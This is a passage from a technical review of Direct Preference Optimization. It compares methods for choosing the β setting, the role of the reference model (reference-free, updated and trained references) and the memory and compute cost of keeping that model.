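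Both methods use the policy's own margin to assess a pair, but that margin can be misleading. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the policy strongly favoured a chosen response that answered a question about a singer's life with little more than web links. β-DPO would raise β for this pair, as if the large margin showed a real difference in quality. *SP²DPO* avoids the problem by setting each pair's β before training, based on an analysis of the pair's content.

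On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 26.8% to 35.6% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 40.3% to 46.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 0.9 and 4.1 points. However, Lee and colleagues copied the DPO scores from Meng and colleagues instead of training DPO themselves, and such scores vary a lot between groups. Wu and colleagues trained DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, following Meng and colleagues' settings, and got 21.0%, almost six points below the copied score. β-DPO raised this to 23.6%, which is still lower than the copied DPO score.

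Lee and colleagues did train models with both methods themselves in a smaller test, using Gemma-2-2B and human preference dialogues. Over four values of β, the best ε-DPO model beat the best DPO model. This is better evidence for ε-DPO, though every run used the same learning rate.

### The centred-softplus loss

Kruzhilov leaves β constant and removes it from the size of the update. The derivation starts by dividing the DPO loss by β, then subtracts a constant so that the loss is zero when Δ is zero:

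loss = (1/β) · log( (1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2 )

For any fixed positive β, neither step changes which policy minimises the loss. The gradient does change:

d loss / dΔ = −e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)) = −σ(−βΔ)

The gradient no longer has the factor of β that multiplies it in DPO. For the example pair, its size is 0.463 at β = 0.1 and 0.496 at β = 0.01, compared with 0.0463 and 0.0050 in DPO.

The new loss also behaves sensibly as β approaches zero. For small β,

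loss ≈ −Δ/2 + βΔ²/8

so the limit is −Δ/2. DPO's own loss turns into the constant log 2 in the same limit, and training stops. At β = 0 the new loss pushes every pair with the same force however large its margin becomes. Kruzhilov treats this as a limiting case and doesn't recommend it as a default. In the experiments, runs with β = 0 were less stable than runs with a positive β.

Under the stopping rule from the previous section, training now ends at a margin of Δ = (1/β) · log((1 − τ)/τ). This margin always grows as β shrinks, so the dead zone disappears.

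Under SGD, the new loss should reproduce ordinary DPO if the learning rate is multiplied by β. Kruzhilov tested this with Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, and the validation curves nearly coincided. The test included the two runs from the previous section that had nearly the same loss but very different win rates. With the new loss, both runs use a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so they differ only in β, and their training losses are clearly different. On HelpSteer3, with eight random seeds per setting, the old and new losses showed no statistically significant difference in AlpacaEval 2 or instruction-following scores.

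The new loss makes tuning easier to interpret, mainly under SGD. Kruzhilov does not claim that it beats a well-tuned DPO. With AdamW and the usual values of β, the new loss should change training very little, because AdamW already cancels a constant factor in the gradient. Developers who clip gradients at a fixed size would have to adjust the threshold, since dividing by a β of 0.01 makes the gradients 100 times larger.

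### Length-normalised DPO

Length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, |y|:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − (β/|y_l|) · log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

In the example pair, the chosen response has 20 tokens and a log-ratio of +1, or 0.05 per token. The rejected response has 30 tokens and a log-ratio of −0.5, or about −0.017 per token. The difference is 0.067, compared with a margin of 1.5 in ordinary DPO.

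| Loss | β | β times the difference | Implied chance that the chosen response wins | Loss for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.15 | 53.7% | 0.621 |
| LN-DPO | 0.1 | 0.0067 | 50.2% | 0.690 |
| LN-DPO | 2.25 | 0.15 | 53.7% | 0.621 |
| LN-DPO | 5 | 0.33 | 58.3% | 0.540 |

For two responses of equal length, LN-DPO with a given β is the same as DPO with that β divided by the length. At 200 tokens, β values from 1 to 5 in LN-DPO correspond to 0.005 to 0.025 in DPO. A β of 0.1 in LN-DPO would correspond to 0.0005, and the gradient would almost never weaken much, because the sigmoid term would fall to one tenth only at a difference of 22 per token, compared with 0.44 at β = 5.

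*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that SimPO, which also normalises by length, collapsed when trained with β = 0.1 for three epochs. The paper's final SimPO runs used β = 2.5 and a single epoch, so the longer training may have contributed to the collapse.

Length normalisation should make one β suit a wider range of pairs. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, point out that the variance of DPO's log-ratios grows with response length, so long responses can dominate training. They compared LN-DPO with DPO on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 Medium, tuning β, the learning rate and the number of epochs for both. At their best settings, the two had nearly equal reward-model scores, but LN-DPO's responses were 16% shorter and its KL divergence from the SFT model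 was 26% lower. LN-DPO was also much less sensitive to the settings. DPO's 75th-percentile run was far worse than its best one, while LN-DPO's was not.

Some of this steadiness may come from the choice of grid. The DPO runs covered β from 0.01 to 0.5, a fifty-fold range, while the LN-DPO runs covered 1 to 3.5. The best DPO model's responses averaged 120 tokens, and at that length the LN-DPO grid corresponds to DPO values between 0.008 and 0.029. Ahrabian and colleagues note that many of their DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model, as one would expect if β was too high. DPO might also have looked steadier on a grid of small β values.

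LN-DPO has nevertheless become a common choice in open recipes. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, and only LN-DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. The paper then tuned LN-DPO further, so its final result doesn't show what the same tuning would have done for DPO.

### Adjusting a target margin with mutual information

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, propose a method called RMiPO. It adjusts a target margin γ for each pair and leaves β alone. It builds on SimPO, so its loss uses only the policy's length-normalised log-probabilities:

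loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

To set γ, RMiPO measures how much the prompt raises the probability of each response. This quantity, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is log π_θ(y|x) − log π_θ(y), where π_θ(y) is the response's probability without the prompt. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is likely after almost any prompt, so its PMI is low. With D as the PMI of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the rule is

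γ = 0.3 + 1.3 · e^(−max(0, D))

γ is 1.6 if the prompt doesn't favour the chosen response, 0.78 at D = 1 and 0.36 at D = 3. RMiPO therefore requires the largest reward difference where the policy separates the responses least.

Liao and colleagues adjust γ instead of β because they argue that β only rescales the gradient, while γ determines where training settles. They overlook the β inside the sigmoid. With a fixed γ and some flipped labels, the policy gap at which correct and flipped labels balance is inversely proportional to β, so β also affects where training settles.

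These are their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

| Method | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| β-DPO | 15.7 | 23.6 | 23.5 | 43.4 |
| ε-DPO | 22.0 | 35.6 | 26.0 | 46.4 |
| RMiPO | 22.3 | 38.1 | 25.2 | 49.1 |

RMiPO is ahead of ε-DPO in three of the four columns, by at most 2.7 points. Liao and colleagues write that they tuned every baseline extensively, but the Instruct scores for DPO, β-DPO and ε-DPO match those in earlier publications to the decimal, so these scores were probably copied.

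Scores for the same method can differ a lot between research groups. SimPER, a reference-free loss with neither β nor γ, scores 37.8% and 48.5% in the two Instruct columns of Liao and colleagues' comparison. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, trained Instruct versions of the same models with SimPER and got 24.5% and 37.2%. Differences of two or three points between RMiPO and ε-DPO are therefore weak evidence of which is better.

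### Does the tuning go away?

None of these methods removes the need to choose β and the learning rate, and three of them add settings.

| Method | Added settings | The DPO it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | α, share of pairs kept, speed of the running averages | β = 0.1 and one learning rate in the dialogue tests |
| ε-DPO | ε | Published scores; four values of β at one learning rate in the Gemma test |
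| Centred softplus | None | DPO with matching settings, as a check of the theory |
| LN-DPO | None | A joint search over β, learning rate and epochs |
| RMiPO | Lower and upper limits for γ | Apparently published scores for the Instruct models |

Some added settings need less care than β. In Lee and colleagues' search, ε = 0.01 was best for both models, although the best learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁷ for one and 7 × 10⁻⁷ for the other. β-DPO needs more careful tuning. It did best with α between 0.6 and 1.0, and the best share of pairs to filter out was 30% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 50% for the smallest.

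RMiPO keeps γ between 0.3 and 1.6, the same range that Liao and colleagues list for tuning SimPO, so the method relies on the results of earlier searches. They acknowledge that it spares developers manual tuning but does not reduce the number of parameters, and that it works only if β is already in a reasonable range.

LN-DPO is the only one of the five methods tested against a DPO tuned over β and the learning rate together. In that test, it worked well over a wider range of settings than DPO, but its best result was almost no better. *AdaDPO* (2026), which rebalances DPO's gradient updates, had similar results. Its recommended version trained stably over the widest range of β, but its best Arena-Hard result was not significantly different from DPO's.

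Developers who use LN-DPO still sweep hyperparameters. *Olmo 3* kept β at 5 and searched over the learning rate and the number of preference pairs. The final learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and more than twelve times higher, at 10⁻⁶, for the chat model of the same size. *Apertus 1.5* swept the learning rate, β and the batch size for both DPO and LN-DPO.

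## What does the reference model contribute, and when does it hold training back?

For each pair, the reference model contributes one fixed number, the reference gap, which the DPO loss subtracts from the policy gap. Liu and colleagues tested DPO without this subtraction. Other groups have replaced the usual copy of the SFT model with a different reference, or changed the reference during training.

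### Training without the subtraction

The simplest way to remove the reference is to set the reference gap to zero for every pair:

loss = −log σ( β · [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)] )

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with this loss on UltraFeedback and looked for its best β. They also tried an intermediate version, in which the reference is the SFT model run without the prompt. Such a reference measures only how likely a response is as a piece of text. These are the results at the best β for each objective, with length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

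| Objective | Best β | Win rate (%) | Mean response length | Pairs in which the policy favours the chosen response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before preference training | – | 7.57 | 205.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 359.4 | 60.5 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 744.5 | 69.7 |
| Reference run without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 389.3 | 60.2 |

All three objectives improve on the SFT model, so preference training can work without a reference. But the model trained without one wrote responses twice as long as DPO's and still won fewer comparisons. The 3.4-point difference in win rate could be noise, but the difference in length is too large to be noise.

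To explain what the reference-free loss optimises, Liu and colleagues repeat the DPO derivation with a different starting objective. In place of a penalty on KL divergence, it has a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

maximise: average reward of the policy's responses + β · H(π_θ)

H(π_θ) is the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over responses drawn from the policy. The best policy is now proportional to exp( r(x, y)/β ), with no π_ref in front. Solving for the reward gives

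r(x, y) = β · log π_opt(y|x) + β · log Z(x)

As in DPO, the Z(x) term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, and what remains is exactly the loss above.

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, because if there are N possible responses and the reference gives each a probability of 1/N, the KL divergence from it is log N − H(π_θ). A uniform reference gives a fluent answer and a random string of tokens the same probability. It also puts nearly all of its probability on strings of the maximum length, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are 32,000 times as many strings of 101 tokens as of 100.

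The long responses in the experiment fit this account. So does the result of running the reference without the prompt, which kept the mean length within 10% of DPO's even though the reference had no information about the question. Much of the reference's effect on length therefore seems to come from having some model of ordinary text in the loss.

Liu and colleagues also compared the probability that each trained model gave the end-of-sequence token at the end of chosen and rejected responses. Training without a reference made this probability more extreme overall, but it differed less between chosen and rejected responses than it did with DPO.

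The best β, 100, also seems oddly high beside DPO's 0.01. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model needs a strong entropy bonus to avoid degenerate output. The gradient supports this explanation. At β = 100, the factor σ(−β · policy gap) falls to 0.1 once the chosen response leads by only 0.022 in log-probability. Training therefore acts almost entirely on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, and largely stops adjusting each pair once the order is right.

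Because this experiment puts nothing in the reference's place, SimPO and ORPO could still do better.

### When a pair counts as learned but the ranking is still wrong

Subtracting the reference gap helps keep the policy close to ordinary text, but it can also hide pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Suppose the reference gap for a pair is −10, so the reference gives the rejected response e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the probability of the chosen one. Training then raises the policy gap to −5. The margin Δ is now +5, so the pair counts as correctly ordered under DPO. At β = 0.1, the implied chance that the chosen response wins is 62%, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474. But the policy still gives the rejected response about 148 times the probability of the chosen one.

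How much this slows learning depends on β. The factor σ(−βΔ) weights the pair in the update, and it starts at 0.5 when the reference is a copy of the policy. For this pair it has dropped to 0.49 at β = 0.01, 0.38 at β = 0.1, and 0.007 at β = 1. At β = 1 the pair has almost stopped affecting the policy, even though the policy still ranks it wrongly. At the two smaller values, the pair still moves the policy towards the correct ranking.

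Liu and colleagues measured how often the two rankings agree with the labels in the UltraFeedback validation set. "Reward" ranks responses by DPO's implicit reward, which is measured relative to the reference model, and "policy" ranks them by the policy's own probabilities. All figures are percentages.

| β | Mistral-7B, reward | Mistral-7B, policy | Tulu-2-7B, reward | Tulu-2-7B, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
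| Before DPO | – | 43.5 | – | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 77.3 | 46.2 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Lowering β hardly changes the reward ranking but greatly improves the policy ranking, because a smaller β requires a larger margin, which can overcome a more negative reference gap.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found the same weakness in released models. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested, including Zephyr and Llama 2 Chat, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. They also worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share p of annotators prefers the chosen response, the optimal policy satisfies

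policy gap = reference gap + (1/β) · log( p/(1 − p) )

With a reference gap of −10, the optimal policy favours the chosen response only if p exceeds 52.5% at β = 0.01, 73% at β = 0.1 and 99.995% at β = 1. Chen and colleagues applied the formula to a dataset with several annotators per pair. For Zephyr, the ideal policy's median accuracy over a range of β was 99%, compared with 42% for the actual model.

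The objective therefore allows nearly all of these rankings to be right, but models trained in practice get fewer of them right. Part of the shortfall is a failure to generalise, since Zephyr's DPO stage used UltraFeedback rather than the pairs in this test. But Chen and colleagues also found low accuracy on training data, and DPO seldom reversed a ranking that the reference had wrong. At β = 0.1, the loss on a pair has to fall below 0.313 to reverse a reference gap of −10, and below 0.007 to reverse a gap of −50.

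Length accounts for some of the errors. Chosen responses are usually longer, which tends to lower their total log-probability. When Chen and colleagues divided each log-probability by the response's length, Zephyr's accuracy rose from 42% to 54%. They caution that the normalised accuracy may mean little in practice, because it is unclear how to generate text from length-normalised probabilities.

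A higher ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee a better model. The model trained without a reference had a higher accuracy than DPO's best model but a lower win rate, and Tulu-2-7B at β = 0.005 ranked 68% of pairs correctly while producing degenerate output. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while the policy is close to the reference, then move in opposite directions once the policy has moved too far from it. A policy generates text by drawing from all possible responses, so it will rarely reproduce either response in a pair. It can rank the two correctly and still have moved much of its probability to responses worse than both.

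### Which model makes a good reference?

Liu and colleagues also replaced the SFT model with two stronger references: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has a win rate of 20.55% on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at 34.40%. The table gives the win rates of the trained policies, in per cent:

| Policy | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
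| Mistral-7B | Mistral-Instruct | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 |
| Tulu-2-7B | Mistral-Instruct | 7.61 | 7.85 | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate |
| Tulu-2-7B | Llama-3-70B | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 |

With Mistral-Instruct as its reference, Mistral-7B scored above 16.25%, its best result with the standard reference, at every β from 0.01 to 10. A good reference can make it much less important to choose β precisely. The best β rose to 1, which makes sense because a higher β keeps the model closer to its reference. This helps when the reference is already the better model, but holds training back when the reference is the model that needs improving.

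The same reference harmed Tulu-2-7B: its best score, 7.85%, was below the 8.50% it had before DPO, and its output was degenerate at β = 0.1 and below. Liu and colleagues think the reference has to resemble the policy. Mistral-7B and Mistral-Instruct come from the same base model, while Tulu-2-7B comes from Llama 2. Tulu-2-7B did do better with Llama-3-70B than with the standard reference, even though the two models split text into different tokens, but only by 0.7 points. Four combinations of models are also not much evidence for such a rule.

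The best result, 20.25% from the trained Mistral-7B, was slightly below the 20.55% of its reference, Mistral-Instruct, so a developer who already had the reference could have used it directly. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the reference matters than as a method for training a model.

When the reference differs from the starting policy, Δ is not zero at the start of training, so pairs begin with different weights. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls the reference a "data weight adjuster" for this reason. A pair that the reference confidently ranks in the right order begins with a weight above 0.5, and a pair ranked the wrong way round begins with a lower one.

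### Moving the reference during training

As training proceeds, a frozen reference describes a model that the policy has left behind. Xu and colleagues call such a reference stale and argue that it weakens the gradient. They tested this on mathematics problems by copying the policy into the reference at regular intervals, which returns every margin to zero. The measure was the share of pairs in which the model gave the correct solution the higher log-probability:

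| Method | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO, frozen reference | 50 |
| DPO, new reference every 2,000 steps | 68 |
| DPO, new reference every 1,000 or 500 steps | 71 |
| DPO, new reference every 200 steps | 73 |
| SimPO, no reference | 75 |

The improvement is large, but its cause is less clear than the word "stale" suggests. The reference gap for a pair is constant, so it can't progressively weaken the gradient. The gradient weakens because the policy gap grows, and SimPO's gradient weakens in the same way. The reference gap determines how early this happens, and it happens too early on pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. Xu and colleagues also kept DPO at β = 0.1. In Liu and colleagues' tests, lowering β raised the same kind of accuracy by more than 20 points, so a smaller β might have produced part of the improvement without changing the reference.

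A frozen reference does limit movement. In another of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, SimPO's divergence from the starting model was 82 times DPO's.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, had already turned reference updates into a method, TR-DPO (trust-region DPO). It has two versions:

- Soft update, after every step: π_ref ← α · π_θ + (1 − α) · π_ref
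- Hard update, after every K steps: π_ref ← π_θ

The soft update mixes the parameters of the two models, with a weight α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the method is ordinary DPO. Both versions depart from DPO's derivation, which assumes a fixed reference.

During DPO training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall, so the policy must be giving more probability to responses outside the dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to prevent this known side effect. They suspect it is hard to reverse because the loss flattens as margins grow. The loss's second derivative with respect to the margin Δ is β² · σ(βΔ) · σ(−βΔ), which is about 38 times smaller at βΔ = 5 than at zero. Updating the reference returns the margins to zero or near it, which restores the curvature.

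In a small artificial decision problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, and both versions of TR-DPO reduced this shift. The result supports updating the reference, but it doesn't show that curvature is why this helps.

On summarisation and dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, values of α between 0.5 and 0.6 worked well, as did a hard update every 512 steps. At α = 0.6, the reference is less than two steps behind a policy that moves at a steady pace. The margins then stay close to zero, and every pair keeps a weight of about 0.5 however well the policy has learned it. Pan and colleagues similarly argue that frequent updates push the weights towards equality. Little in the loss then keeps the policy near the original SFT model, so the learning rate and length of training have to limit the drift.

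Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that drift is harmless if quality improves. In their dialogue tests, GPT-4 rated responses for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness, and TR-DPO scored higher than DPO at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. This suggests that TR-DPO's advantage doesn't come only from letting the policy move further from that model. For Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, they report that TR-DPO scored 9.5 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard.

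Another group also found that TR-DPO beat DPO, but not always by as much. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, trained four models with TR-DPO. On Arena-Hard, it beat DPO by 8.0 points for the base version of Llama-3-8B, but by only 1.0 to 2.8 points for the other three.

### Starting again with a trained model as the reference

Pre-DPO, the method of Pan and colleagues, keeps the reference frozen but chooses it differently. It trains on the same data twice:

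1. Train the SFT model with DPO or SimPO in the usual way.
2. Freeze the result and make it the reference, which Pan and colleagues call the guiding reference model.
3. Go back to the original SFT model and train it with DPO against this reference.

The guide's gaps show which pairs the model learned in the first run. Suppose two pairs both have a policy gap of zero in the SFT model, and the guide's gaps for them are 20 and −10. At β = 0.1, their weights at the start of the second run are 0.88 and 0.27, whereas ordinary DPO would give both 0.5. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model can learn and less to pairs that are too difficult or that conflict with the rest.

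These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

| Model | DPO | Pre-DPO, guide from DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO, guide from SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B Base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

Pre-DPO scores higher in every comparison, by 2.5 points on average. The DPO baseline is stronger than in many such studies, because Pan and colleagues tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1 and then tuned the learning rate for the two best. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the best β was usually larger with the better reference. It rose from 0.005 to 0.2 for Qwen2.5-7B Base.

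Since Pre-DPO trains twice, Pan and colleagues compared it with two epochs of ordinary DPO. The second epoch raised Llama-3.2-3B Base from 10.5% to 11.0% and lowered the Instruct version from 36.3% to 35.2%. Pre-DPO reached 12.5% with Base and 39.3% with Instruct, using the same amount of computation, so extra training doesn't explain its gains.

They also split UltraFeedback into halves, A and B, to test whether the guide needs to have trained on the same pairs as the model. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on A, the win rate was 11.6% with the standard reference, 12.9% with a guide from B and 13.9% with a guide from A, which suggests that training the guide on the same pairs helps. When the model was trained on B, however, all three scores were between 13.8% and 14.1%, so the choice of reference made almost no difference.

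Liu and colleagues had tried nearly the same procedure in 2024. They used their best DPO-trained Mistral-7B as the reference and trained the original SFT model again. The new model scored 16.75% at β = 1, half a point above its reference, but scored below the reference at the four other values of β. Pre-DPO's advantage may therefore depend on the model, or on a careful search for β in the second run.

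### Ignoring the reference where it favours the rejected response

Better references still rank many pairs wrongly. Yuan and colleagues measured the reference gap on UltraFeedback for several versions of Llama-3-8B, and even the version trained with SimPO favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. They call these pairs pessimistic and the early loss of gradient on them "premature satisfaction".

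Their method, HyPO (hybrid DPO), replaces a negative reference gap with zero:

loss = −log σ( β · [policy gap − max(0, reference gap)] )

This loss is ordinary DPO when the reference favours the chosen response, and the reference-free loss from the start of the section when it favours the rejected one. For the pair with a reference gap of −10 and a policy gap of −5, the margin falls from +5 under DPO to −5. At β = 0.1, this raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.974 and the pair's weight from 0.38 to 0.62.

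Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with β = 1, a reference gap of −3 and a policy gap of −1, which give a DPO weight of only 0.12. But they trained DPO with β at 0.01 or 0.1, and the same pair has a weight of 0.50 at 0.01 and 0.45 at 0.1. At these smaller values, HyPO should matter mainly for pairs with a reference gap of many tens or more, which can easily occur when responses are hundreds of tokens long.

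The clearest test changed nothing except the treatment of negative gaps. Yuan and colleagues trained the same SFT version of Llama-3-8B with both losses, at β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, using the SFT model as the reference. The table also includes DPO with a small extra term that raises the probability of the chosen response:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Pairs in which the policy favours the chosen response (%) |
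|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |
| HyPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |

After correcting for length, HyPO's win rate was 4.5 points higher than DPO's, and training took about the same time. Its raw win rate was 6.6 points higher, which suggests that its responses were also longer.

The paper's main results are higher, with 34.7% for the same model, but they also use a reference model already trained with SimPO and a loss that requires an additional margin of 10 on every pair. Ignoring negative gaps accounts for less than half of the 10.4-point gain over DPO. In the main comparison, TR-DPO reached 31.8%, more than HyPO did with the standard reference. Yuan and colleagues also chose settings by the lowest validation loss, from two learning rates and two values of β. Losses at different values of β aren't comparable, so some baselines may not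 have had their best settings.

HyPO raises the weight of pessimistic pairs because the policy still ranks them incorrectly, while Pre-DPO lowers it because the guide failed to learn them. The full version of HyPO combines the two ideas. Its SimPO-trained reference gives extra weight to pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin, and the zero floor prevents it from reducing the weight of the others. Replacing this reference with the SFT model lowered the win rate by 5.4 points for the base model and 4.2 for the Instruct model.

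When the reference model ranks a pair differently from its label, the right treatment depends on whether the label is correct. HyPO's extra weight is useful if the label is correct, because the policy can learn from the pair, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO could amplify the error if it is wrong. Training both methods on data with a known share of flipped labels would show how much noise makes Pre-DPO's more cautious weighting the better choice.

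## What does the reference model cost in memory and compute, and how much of that can be avoided?

DPO trainers usually keep the reference model in GPU memory and run it alongside the policy at every step. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this adds about an eighth to the memory for the weights and training states, and about a third to the computation. A developer can often avoid the extra memory without changing the loss.

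### Memory

The reference takes less memory than the policy because it doesn't learn. For each parameter, the policy needs a weight, a gradient and several numbers for the optimiser, while the reference needs only the weight. According to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, the Adam optimiser needs 16 bytes per parameter in mixed precision, which combines 16-bit arithmetic with a 32-bit copy of the weights. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks the total down as follows:

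| Item | Bytes per parameter | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 14 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 8 | 56 GB |
| Policy, total | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |

Removing the reference lowers the total from 126 GB to 112 GB, or 11%. The saving is a slightly smaller share of peak memory, because training also stores activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. When Meng and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO's peak memory per GPU was about 10% lower than DPO's.

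Some accounts put the extra memory use much higher. Lambert writes that running both models together doubles memory use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes removing the reference as doubling available memory, and puts the saving at about 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. That figure is right for 16-bit weights, but it is only an eighth of the 1,120 GB that the policy itself needs.

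The reference model can double the memory used on each GPU if the trainer splits the policy across GPUs but not the reference. Trainers often split the policy's 112 GB this way, which puts 14 GB on each of eight GPUs. A complete copy of the reference on every GPU adds another 14 GB to each, while splitting the reference too adds only 1.75 GB.

The reference adds proportionally more memory when the policy is trained with a memory-saving optimiser. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cuts AdamW's requirement from 16 to 7 bytes per parameter, partly by storing the running averages in 8 bits. A 7-billion-parameter policy then needs 49 GB, and a 16-bit reference adds 14 GB, or 29%. An example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used open training library, loads the reference in 8-bit precision, which would reduce it to 7 GB. The rounding slightly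 changes the reference's log-probabilities, so the margin Δ no longer starts at exactly zero.

Other parts of DPO training can use as much memory as the reference model. At each position, a model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, trained Qwen3-4B while computing these scores only for the response tokens, which are the only ones the loss uses. Peak memory per accelerator fell from 23.6 GB to 14.7 GB, and the loss stayed the same. That saved 8.9 GB, more than the 8 GB a 16-bit reference of this size would occupy.

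### Computation

A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, which computes log-probabilities. If a forward pass on a preference pair counts as one unit, the policy takes three units because it runs both passes, and the reference takes one because it needs no gradients. DPO therefore takes four units per pair, and removing the reference reduces compute by about 25%. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) divides DPO's work into the same parts.

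*ORPO* (2024) reports that it needs half as many forward passes as DPO, two per pair instead of four. The count is correct, but the backward pass, which makes up half of DPO's computation, stays the same.

Meng and colleagues measured a reduction in run time of roughly 20%. Gradient checkpointing may explain why it was not 25%. This technique saves memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, and it is on by default in all of the library's trainers, according to Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage*. The policy then needs a second forward pass, so a run takes four units of compute without a reference and five with one, and removing the reference saves 20%. Communication between GPUs could also reduce the saving, because some of that communication takes the same time with or without a reference.

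A developer can save a similar amount of time while keeping the reference model. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran both responses forward but computed gradients through only one, picked at random, and doubled its weight to keep the gradient correct on average. Training Qwen3-4B took 128 minutes instead of 188, or 32% less time. However, mean accuracy on seven benchmarks fell by 0.25 to 0.45 points across three comparisons, two with this model and one with Mistral-7B.

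### Computing the log-probabilities once

A frozen reference gives the same log-probabilities for a pair every time, so the trainer can compute them for the whole dataset before training, save two numbers per pair, and remove the reference from memory. For UltraFeedback's 61,100 training pairs, these numbers take up about half a megabyte.

If the reference is the policy's starting point, the trainer never needs to load a second model. It can score the dataset with the policy before the first update and cache the log-probabilities. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes this procedure in the open-source training code open-instruct. *Tulu 3* used cached log-probabilities to train its 70-billion-parameter model. It also ran the chosen and rejected responses through the model separately, which lowers peak memory use further. In tests on Llama 3.1, the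 training loss was nearly identical with both changes.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if it ran the reference model separately, but say this isn't standard practice. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* has this option, though it is off by default. SimPO's 10% memory saving is therefore relative to the usual implementation of DPO, and caching the reference model's outputs can remove it.

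Caching saves less computation than memory. In a single epoch, the reference still processes every pair once, so the total remains four units per pair. Over three epochs, cached DPO requires 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 units per pair, compared with 12 for ordinary DPO and 9 for SimPO. The scoring pass can use larger batches than training, which makes it somewhat faster. The saved values also don't depend on β or the learning rate, so a developer can reuse them when trying different settings on the same data.

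### Switching off an adapter

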